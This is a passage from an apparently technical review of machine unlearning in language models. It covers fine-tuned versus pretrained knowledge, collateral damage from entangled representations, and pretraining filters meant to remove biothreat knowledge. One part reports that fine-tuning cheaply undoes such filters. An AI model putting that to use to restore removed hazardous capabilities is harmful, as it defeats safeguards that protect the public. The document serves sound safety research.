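The first part of Chew and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns knowledge injected by fine-tuning, which moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model, which never contained the target knowledge and still has all its other knowledge, so the retention cost is zero.

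With pretrained knowledge there is no such point to return to, because $\theta_0$ already contains the target. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the target score has to fall. The second part of the proposition makes three assumptions about weights near $\theta_0$:

- Moving the weights a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$.
- Other knowledge is near its best, so a small move can improve it at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance.
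- Any move, in any direction, also carries a penalty to other knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$.

By the first assumption, lowering the target score by $\gamma$ requires a move of at least $m=\gamma/K$. By the other two, a move of distance $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is also smaller than $\mu m/2$, the penalty outweighs any possible improvement at every distance that is large enough for forgetting. The retention cost is then positive and at least

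$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu m^2-\varepsilon_0 m$$

With made-up values of $\gamma=1$, $K=2$, $\mu=4$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.2$, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the loss of other knowledge is at least $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

The algebra is sound, but the result depends mostly on the third assumption, which rules out any direction in which a model could lose the target and nothing else. The two sides disagree about whether such directions exist, so the proposition can't settle the matter. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and describe the bound as conditional.

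In one of their own experiments, a model lost pretrained knowledge without scoring lower on the knowledge it was meant to keep. SCRUB, one of the nine methods, trains a model to diverge from a copy of the original on the forget set while staying close to it on the retain set. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SCRUB lowered the average of the six reported test scores from about 73 to 16 for the real targets to be forgotten, while the average for the real targets to be kept rose from about 71 to 75. Since SCRUB also trained on the kept targets, the model may have improved on them or just got used to the question format. These scores don't cover knowledge outside both sets, which could still have been damaged.

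The first part of the proposition has a different weakness, which is that it measures lost capability against the model before fine-tuning and so ignores anything useful that fine-tuning added. In TOFU, fine-tuning teaches the model about both the fictional authors it should remember and those it should forget, so restoring the original weights would erase both. To match the reference model, which is fine-tuned only on the authors to be remembered, a method has to remove what the model learned about some authors and keep what it learned about the others.

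Benchmarks differ in whether a method could succeed by simply undoing the fine-tuning. For Random Birthdays, that would have been a perfect solution, because Deeb and Roger's retain set was a selection of MMLU questions. This may be one reason two methods did so well there. In Kawakami and colleagues' experiment, undoing the fine-tuning would not have lowered the MMBench score, but it would have erased knowledge of the 50 invented people to be kept. Gradient ascent seems to have had a similar effect. It preserved the model's general ability, but when it lowered accuracy on photo questions about the people to be forgotten from 78.0% to 9.6%, accuracy about the people to be kept also fell, from 70.0% to 14.8%.

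An unlearning method may fail to recover a model's earlier weights even when they are a perfect solution. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders. The datasets covered following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The researchers then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, without a retain set.

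When the model learned the refusals last, the checkpoint saved just before that stage was an exact retain-only reference, because it had learned everything except the refusals. Yet in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals disappeared most slowly with this order. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned to refuse first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned to refuse last.

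Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect. It counts against the idea that what a model learned last is easiest to remove. However, slower forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, so the nearby checkpoint may still have reduced that damage. Refusing is also a behaviour rather than a fact, so unlearning might affect facts such as birthdays differently.

### How often the model saw the fact

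Injected facts usually appear in training less often than pretrained ones. A capital city may appear next to the name of its country many thousands of times in pretraining, whereas an invented person appears in a handful of sentences, each repeated a few times in fine-tuning.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the effect of frequency on its own. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with randomly drawn details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. For one sixth of the people, the training data included ten times as many biographies, repeating the same facts in different words. It also included questions about half of the people, to teach the models to answer them. By the end of training, the models answered unseen questions with around 80% accuracy, about equally well for people who appeared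 often in the data and those who appeared less often.

Krishnan and colleagues then made models unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, by training on questions and answers. In the smallest model under gradient ascent, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when they prompted the model with the start of a biography, it still completed the employer about 20 points more accurately for the frequent people than for the others. The pattern held for larger models and for SimNPO. It did not appear when they trained the model to reply "I don't know", because biography completion then stayed above 98% for both groups.

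All these facts entered the models in the same way and had equally few links to other knowledge, and there was no earlier checkpoint to return to for any of them. Only the number of exposures made a difference. An experimenter who asked only the questions would have missed this, because both groups looked equally forgotten on them.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same tendency for real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They counted how often a country appears near its capital, or a book near its author, in that data. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the common facts less. Even when its answers about common facts got worse, its performance on true-or-false versions of the questions stayed above 99%. This experiment is more realistic than the one with invented biographies,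 but it isolates the effect of frequency less well, because a famous capital is also connected to more other facts than an obscure one.

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports that after a model had seen the examples once, how well it had memorized an example was only weakly related to how hard that example was to unlearn. The relationship became strong when the model saw the examples repeatedly.

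Frequency could therefore partly explain why injected facts were easier to remove in the three direct comparisons. None of the comparisons controlled for frequency, and a birthday repeated as often as the date of a king's accession might be much harder to remove.

### Four differences in one comparison

The labels "injected" and "pretrained" combine at least four properties that could affect how easily a method removes a fact: whether the model learned it in a short round of fine-tuning or in pretraining, how often the model saw it, how many links it has to other knowledge, and whether there is an earlier checkpoint that lacks the fact but has everything else that matters.

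The table lists which properties differed between the groups that each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Route into the model | Number of exposures | Links to other knowledge | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, birthdays and pretrained facts | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Kawakami and colleagues, invented people and celebrities | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
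| Chew and colleagues, invented and real faces and landmarks | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Krishnan and colleagues, invented biographies | Same | Differs | Same | Same |
| Krishnan and colleagues, real facts in OLMo-7B | Same | Differs | Probably differs | Same |
| Yu and colleagues, order of fine-tuning | Same | Same | Same | Differs |

The three direct comparisons show that the differences between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge, taken together, affect how easily it can be removed, at least for some methods. Only the experiment with invented biographies isolates the effect of exposure. Yu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the earlier checkpoint, but changing the order of training also changes how recently the model learned the material.

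None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Doing so would require teaching two models the same facts, repeated equally often, one in pretraining and the other in fine-tuning, and then applying the same unlearning method to both. *Hubble* (2025) provides part of this setup. It inserted synthetic biographies and passages from books into pretraining data a known number of times, and trained standard models without the insertions for comparison.

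They used RMU and two other methods on a model with eight billion weights, trying to remove half of the texts it had seen 256 times and keep the other half. All three methods moved the model closer to the standard one on the texts to be forgotten, but they also damaged its memory of the texts to be kept. Synthetic biographies can evidently be hard to remove selectively when a model learns them in pretraining. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same biographies, so it can't establish whether learning them that way would have made them easier to remove.

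*Hubble* also varied when the inserted texts appeared in the pretraining of smaller models. Models trained on the texts only in the first quarter of pretraining no longer had them memorized by the end, while models trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. Retention of pretrained knowledge therefore depends partly on timing. Facts that appear early and never again can fade without any unlearning, so the pretrained facts that survive to be tested are mostly ones that appeared late or repeatedly.

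There is a little evidence that models store facts differently depending on whether they learn them in pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a simple classifier trained to recognize text that a model had memorized in pretraining did no better than chance on secrets injected by fine-tuning. The experiment used only five secrets and a model with 70 million weights, so the result may not carry over to larger models. *Behemoth* (2026) raises the same concern about injected facts and avoids it by training models entirely on synthetic data, though the data only loosely resembles real text.

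Critics of stand-ins care most about differences in how knowledge is linked to other knowledge, but none of these comparisons varies those links alone. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that celebrities were hard to forget because pretraining had tied them to other people and things. Their results would fit equally well if the model had seen the celebrities more often, learned them better, or updated different weights when learning them. Only experiments that vary the links directly can separate these explanations.

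No study has used weapons-related knowledge as the real half of a matched pair. Deeb and Roger came closest, since WMDP-Deduped was one of their pretrained sets, but they compared it with birthdays rather than with invented facts about biology or computer security. The results on frequency suggest that hazardous knowledge won't all be equally easy to remove. A production detail that appears in a few obscure papers may be more like one of the rarely seen biographies than like the capital of France, and may be easier to remove than most of the pretrained facts in these experiments. Textbook microbiology would probably be harder to remove, because a model has seen it many times and in many forms.

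## Does entanglement cause collateral damage?

Critics of stand-ins assume that unlearning does more harm when the target is entangled with knowledge worth keeping, so an invented author would be easy to remove without much damage. The comparisons of injected and pretrained knowledge could not test this assumption because the two kinds also differed in other ways. Newer experiments vary entanglement more directly and mostly support the assumption, but what they vary is not quite what the critics mean by entanglement.

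The debate uses one word for three relations between a target and other knowledge:

- overlap in text, where the same passages or very similar sentences contain both
- logical or conceptual dependence, where one fact follows from others or makes sense only to someone who knows them
- shared internal representation, where the model uses the same weights and similar activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to produce both

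Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it damages other knowledge only where that knowledge relies on the same weights. Similar wording and logical dependence contribute to collateral damage to the extent that they lead the model to use the same weights for the knowledge being removed and for related knowledge. Two facts can be worded similarly without either implying the other, as with "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid".

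### How one step of forgetting harms other knowledge

The forget loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the forget set, and the retain loss is the same measure for the retain set. Each has a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. Call these gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. A gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_f$. If the step is short enough to treat the retain loss as a straight slope, then

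$$L_r(\theta+\eta g_f)-L_r(\theta)\approx\eta\,g_r\cdot g_f$$

The dot product $g_r\cdot g_f$ is the product of the gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so the step raises the forget loss by about 0.1. With a cosine of 0, the retain loss does not change. With a cosine of 0.8, it rises by about 0.08, so the model loses the retained knowledge almost as fast as the target. With a negative cosine, the step would lower the retain loss.

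Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked this dot product while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU by gradient ascent. The harm to performance on data outside the forget set followed the same course as the forgetting and reached a similar size.

Conversely, an ordinary training step on retained text lowers the forget loss by the same $\eta\,g_r\cdot g_f$, so repairing damaged knowledge tends to bring the target back. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, saw this when they retrained a model on examples closely related to the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set rose even though they held the average forget loss steady. Li and colleagues kept biology papers out of RMU's retain set because of a similar worry.

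A large dot product doesn't make damage inevitable, because the developer can choose a different step. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) works out the best one. Let $g_f$ be (1, 0) and $g_r$ be (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. The gradient-ascent step (0.1, 0) raises the forget loss by 0.1 and the retain loss by 0.08, as before. The step (0.06, −0.08) is just as long but raises the forget loss by only 0.06, so the model forgets more slowly. To a first approximation, it leaves the retain loss unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.

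In general, suppose a step of length $R$ has to raise the forget loss by $Q$, and both gradients have length 1. Some damage is unavoidable only if the cosine is larger than

$$\sqrt{1-(Q/R)^2}$$

which is 0.8 in the example. The smallest possible damage rises with the cosine, and no harmless step exists if the gradients point in exactly the same direction. A step chosen this way spares only the knowledge that $g_r$ represents, so topics missing from the retain set are as unprotected as they are under RMU.

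This holds only close to the starting weights, so Chen and colleagues limit the length of each step. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2c$, where $c$ is the curvature of the retain loss in the direction $g_f$. If $c$ is 2, a step of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the retain loss even when the gradients are at right angles, and a step of 1 adds 1. Curvature may account for most of the damage in a well-trained model because its average gradient on ordinary text is close to zero.

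A real unlearning run also takes many steps, and both gradients change after each one, so a cosine measured at the start can be a poor guide to the end. The usual training algorithms rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step isn't quite in the direction $g_f$.

### What else a model forgets along with Paris

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight change that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and measured the cosine between that change and the corresponding change for each of several other facts. The scores below are these cosines as percentages. They predict damage from the first step of unlearning, and are not accuracies measured afterwards.

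| Fact | Cosine with the Paris fact |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |
| Mozart is Austrian | 4% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

Unlearning in English that Paris is the capital of France would disturb the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain much more than it would disturb the same fact about Paris in Russian. The Russian sentence states the very fact the model is supposed to forget, while Spain's capital has no bearing on France's, so logical dependence can't explain the difference. Sondej and Yang trace the effect to the model's activations just before the answer, which are very similar across these facts. Making "Paris" less likely could remove the link to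 France, but it could also weaken the model's grasp of what a capital is, or of the rule that an answer should follow "is".

Facts about fiction are also affected. Two facts whose answers are invented cities, Solitude from the game *Skyrim* and Edoras from *The Lord of the Rings*, scored 37% and 19%, well above the real facts about salt and diamond.

Much of the overlap was avoidable. Sondej and Yang used a third capital, Rome, to find the rows and columns of a weight matrix that facts about capitals share, and left those out of the update. The damage to the Madrid fact was then 5% as large as the forgetting that carried over to a reworded version of the Paris fact, compared with 33% when they filtered weights one at a time. They suspect that unlearning biohazardous facts disturbs benign biology knowledge in the same way that unlearning the Paris fact disturbs the Madrid fact, but the experiment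 with capitals doesn't test that.

### Why earlier studies could not isolate the cause

Several studies had already found that entanglement and damage occur together. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning does more damage to retained examples that the model represents more like the forget set. In TOFU, unlearning damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than knowledge of real authors or world facts. But examples that a model represents similarly may also be similar in style, or in when and how often they appeared in training.

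In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out that earlier work on entanglement kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the unlearning algorithm. Neither approach isolates the effect of entanglement. For example, an experimenter who picks a forget set with more overlap also picks different facts, which may be harder to remove for other reasons, such as how well the model had memorized them.

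Measures of overlap in data can also wrongly predict which retained knowledge unlearning will damage. In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang split the BBC News text that a model was meant to retain into two groups by how many of its people, places and other entities also appeared in the forget set. The model did about equally well on questions about each group before unlearning, but afterwards it did worse on the group with less overlap. This may be because shared names are a poor indicator of overlap inside the model, or because the two groups contained different questions.

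Varying the algorithm has a similar drawback. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) pushes the model's representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set, and unlearning improves, but the extra training might help for some reason other than the separation. One of the paper's experiments comes closer to varying the model. The researchers first reshaped the representations with no forgetting objective, then applied a standard unlearning method, which worked better than usual. But the reshaping used the forget-set texts, so it could already have disturbed the knowledge in them.

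The effect of entanglement can reverse depending on the unlearning algorithm. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), more entangled knowledge was more likely to survive unlearning by the *Who's Harry Potter?* method, but less likely to survive gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions. This result concerns how much target knowledge remains, not damage to other knowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that entanglement always makes unlearning harder by the same amount.

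### Six models that differ in entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues varied the model itself, training six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text. The knowledge to forget was biology, about 3.7% of the text. They treated medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science as adjacent topics, and everything else as the retain set.

To control entanglement, the researchers used a training technique called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small group of weights for biology in each of the model's 16 layers. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles changed all the weights as usual.

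The researchers trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They used masking only to produce models that differed in entanglement, so they did not delete the reserved weights afterwards or provide their locations to the unlearning methods.

To check that the technique had worked, the researchers then ran 1,024 passages from each group of topics through each model and averaged the final layer's representations into one point per passage. The biology and non-biology passages formed two clouds of points. One statistic compared the spread within the clouds with the gap between them, and two others measured the distance between the clouds in different ways.

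By all three measures, the clouds moved apart as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The retain set and the adjacent topics, which masking treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent, which Wang and colleagues devised, trains on the retain set while making the forget set less probable. It reduces the tendency of plain gradient ascent to push hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten.
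- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while moving the weights away from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the model's representations of the forget set.

They compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the biology loss. This means the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average. The table shows how much greater the damage was in the model without masking than in the models with masking for at least 60% of training.

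| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | More, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

Another exception in the RMU results was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well as the least entangled ones. RMU also did very little damage in any of the models, about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularization. Its fourfold difference is therefore between two small numbers, and the experiment may simply have been too noisy to show a clear difference on adjacent topics.

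This is the best evidence so far that shared representation causes collateral damage, because the data and algorithms were the same for every model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking could have changed other properties of the models. For example, masking concentrates biology in a few weights as well as separating it from other subjects, and some of the benefit may come from the concentration. The six models also fall into two clusters, three more entangled and three less, so the results are closer to a comparison of two groups than to a smooth trend. The models are also very small by current standards.

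All eight unlearning methods in *RippleBench* did the most damage to topics close to WMDP's biology questions. With the ELM method, the curve of damage against distance was nearly identical in four families of ordinary models, which suggests that the choice of model hardly mattered. This can be reconciled with Wybitul and colleagues' finding if models trained in the usual way on similar web text entangle biology with neighbouring topics to a similar degree. An effect of entanglement would then show up only in models deliberately made to differ, as theirs were.

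### Facts that share a paragraph

Few developers have trained models with selective gradient masking, but all have some influence over the training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether the arrangement of that text matters. They fine-tuned models on the same 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who somebody's father is, and changed only how the text presented them. Some models learned each fact from a separate text. Others learned from paragraphs that ran all the facts about a person together, or from paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact. Every text came in three wordings, so the models saw each fact about equally often.

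Wu and colleagues then tried to remove 100 facts chosen at random, most of which had appeared in the same paragraph as facts the model was supposed to keep. They used two methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

The scores below summarize the trade-off between forgetting and keeping facts. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the facts it was supposed to keep at the same rate as the facts it was supposed to forget, and higher scores are better. For the last row, the researchers removed everything about ten people instead of scattered facts about many people.

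| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama-2-7B, task vectors | Gemma-2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma-2-2B, task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact in its own text | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| One paragraph per person, one sentence per fact | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One paragraph per person, facts run together | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Facts run together, whole people removed | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

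When the facts ran together in a paragraph, the methods could barely remove one without the others. Putting each fact in its own sentence within the same paragraph recovered much of the difference. But on an extended version of TOFU, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B scored 0.58 even with the facts run together, and in Qwen3-4B, separate sentences raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04.

The facts and the logical relations between them were the same in every arrangement, so only the wording made the facts easier or harder to separate. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on mixed paragraphs may store everything about a person under that person's name, but they did not examine the model's representations to check. They also tested only fine-tuned models and left pretrained knowledge to future work.

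If the result carries over to pretraining, it matters for hazardous knowledge, because a sensitive detail in a scientific paper is likely to appear among ordinary laboratory details, often in the same sentence. In TOFU's standard format, most facts have their own question and answer, which is close to the arrangement that made removal easiest.

### What an invented author lacks

TOFU's fictional authors have almost no logical or conceptual ties to anything else. They also overlap little in passages, since each question concerns only one author, although the questions are worded similarly. But unlearning some of them damages the model's knowledge of others, which indicates that they share representations. Virology is entangled in all three ways, which is consistent with RMU's heavy losses on introductory virology.

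Critics emphasize dependence more than any other kind of entanglement, and it is the kind that invented authors most clearly lack, but its effect on collateral damage has been tested the least. Biology depends on chemistry to the same degree in all six of Wybitul and colleagues' models because the models were trained on the same articles. Yet under weighted gradient ascent, the damage to chemistry and the other adjacent topics differed about fourfold between models. The dependence of one subject on another therefore doesn't alone determine how much damage unlearning will do.

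Dependence may still increase the damage if models trained in the usual way tend to use the same weights for a fact and the facts it depends on. This is untested, because none of these experiments varied the logical links on their own. For now, the lack of dependence is a weaker objection to using invented authors in tests of collateral damage than in tests of whether a model can work out what it has forgotten.

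## Can weapons-related knowledge be separated from ordinary science?

A self-contained stand-in, such as a fictional author, is a reasonable test if Mukobi was right that bioweapons knowledge forms a small, separable cluster. If hazardous knowledge is instead spread throughout ordinary science, success in removing knowledge of a fictional author is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge.

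Unlearning experiments are a poor way to tell whether weapons-related knowledge can be separated from ordinary science, because the damage they do depends both on how closely the subjects are connected and on how imprecise the method is. Models perform much worse on introductory virology after RMU, and either factor could be the cause. A better test is to leave the knowledge out of the pretraining data and see what the model can still do. If the model is good at ordinary biology, learning ordinary biology doesn't require the missing knowledge.

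That would prove that a model can learn ordinary science without the hazardous knowledge, though not that an unlearning method could separate them in a model that had already learned both. A model trained without the hazardous text is also a retain-only reference model, which most unlearning experiments on real biology have lacked.

### Leaving biothreat text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and the others after removing documents that resembled the biology papers in WMDP's forget set.

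The filter used a list of 6,178 terms that another language model had extracted from those papers, and it flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller, more scientific portion used at the end of training. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in that final portion and kept those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% of the portion was removed.

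Both filters were broad. The list included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". On a test set of papers and web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about the target topics.

A model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter tests. One leaves out every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 in the first three columns of results.

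| Filter | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Term list, with classifier review in the last portion | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Term list, with classifier review throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the options were hidden, and their general ability hardly changed. Each row comes from a single model, so the small differences between filters may be noise.

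The results for nearby biology are less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology and describe the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor, but their finding of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology. They excluded virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP's questions. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, so the experiment does not test the area where the two sides disagree most.

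### What the filtered models could not work out

Critics of stand-ins worry that a model could infer removed facts from the ordinary science it retains. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on many scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, but they still couldn't answer WMDP questions once the multiple-choice options were hidden. Most of what WMDP tests apparently can't be inferred from the rest of biology, at least by models like these. The researchers acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of the same size, and a model that reasons better might infer more.

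The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. If ordinary biology had already supplied most of the knowledge, they would presumably have learned the rest sooner.

The filtered models could still use such information when given it. In another test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of relevant papers, and the models did well when they could read the abstract. The facts could be separated from the rest of what the models knew, but the skill of reading a biology paper and applying it could not, as Barez and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and capabilities would suggest.

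On WMDP's full set of public biology questions, the strongly filtered model scored 40%, against 53% for the unfiltered one. Some of that 40% may come from text that the filter missed, but much of it probably comes from clues in the wording of the questions. So an unlearning method that pushes a model down to 25% on these questions has probably done more than remove the knowledge, and may have damaged something else.

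A failed side experiment is another reason for caution about these scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, but the models' scores on the proxy questions often went up, even though false texts shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

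### A filter for weapons text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic targeted text about the weapons themselves. They trained a classifier to recognize harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents it flagged, and pretrained new models on the rest.

At the setting the researchers chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of one third of the margin over guessing. They found no significant drop on MMLU chemistry and biology questions, which are harmless but relatively close to the target. Performance on prose, code and mathematics also held up. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

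Filtering can remove some weapons-related knowledge without a measurable loss in school and college science. It is unclear whether the other two thirds could be removed without such a loss. The losses from aggressive filtering could mean that the remaining hazardous knowledge is entangled with ordinary science, or that the classifier had started removing ordinary science by mistake.

Mistakes are likely because the boundary is hard to specify. Chen and colleagues found that the best classifier on their test documents was a large language model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than a model with no filtering. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones used in testing.

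Where labels are good, separation can be much cleaner. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving all viral proteins out of the data for some of them. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% of it for viral ones.

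Maiwald and colleagues didn't have to judge what counted as viral, because a protein's database entry records which organism it comes from, whereas a paragraph about virology has no such record. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid the separation, restoring the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable text, though the text might be harder to get than the money.

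### Confining biology to weights that can be deleted

Even a careful filter misses some of the target knowledge, because an article about hospitals may include a paragraph about bacteria. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model on all the data but steers the unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this into selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The original version interrupted the learning signal as it passed back through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some of the target knowledge into them. The newer version computes the signal normally, then cancels the changes to every weight outside the reserved part.

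As in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (components that pass information between words) and 64 of 4,096 other units. Unlike Wybitul and colleagues, the researchers deleted the biology after training by setting the reserved weights to zero.

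Articles that nobody labelled as biology can still contain some biology. The model should still store most of it in the reserved weights, because they already specialize in biology and so respond most strongly to it. Shilov and colleagues measured how much is learned outside the reserved weights in a simpler experiment, which aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

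For comparison, they also trained two models on filtered versions of Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general text about culture, geography and history, because they had spent more of their training on these subjects. Selective gradient masking did slightly worse than no filtering, about the same loss as from cutting training compute by 5%. General knowledge evidently doesn't depend much on biology.

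Sciences related to biology depend on it. After weak filtering, the model predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment less well than the unfiltered model, even though it had been trained on every article on those subjects and more of its training had gone to them. No unlearning method could have caused this damage, because only biology had been filtered out of the training data. This may be because the subjects share facts, or simply because biology articles explain many of the words that medical articles use.

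Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and the masked model's performance on the adjacent sciences fell between that of the two filtered models. The masked model seems to have learned from the medical articles while absorbing less of the biology in them. It needed as much fine-tuning to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model, and seven times as much as a model unlearned with RMU.

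Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were too small to produce meaningful results on tests like WMDP, so they measured only how well the models predict text. They also think biology's share of Wikipedia is probably larger than the share of hazardous text in real training data.

### Removing medicine and testing biology

Two more studies use medicine as the stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, say they needed a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

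Researchers have filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. For example, a news story about growing vegetables with little water might mention foodborne illness in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole story, but a token filter can hide the medical words and keep the rest.

When token filtering and document filtering reduced a model's medical ability equally, token filtering reduced its biology ability less. In the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably. An unfiltered model would have needed about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as this model did, and this gap in compute grew with model size.

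In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the filtered-out medical documents. The table shows how much several methods raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions in models with about one billion weights. A larger number means more damage.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
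|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
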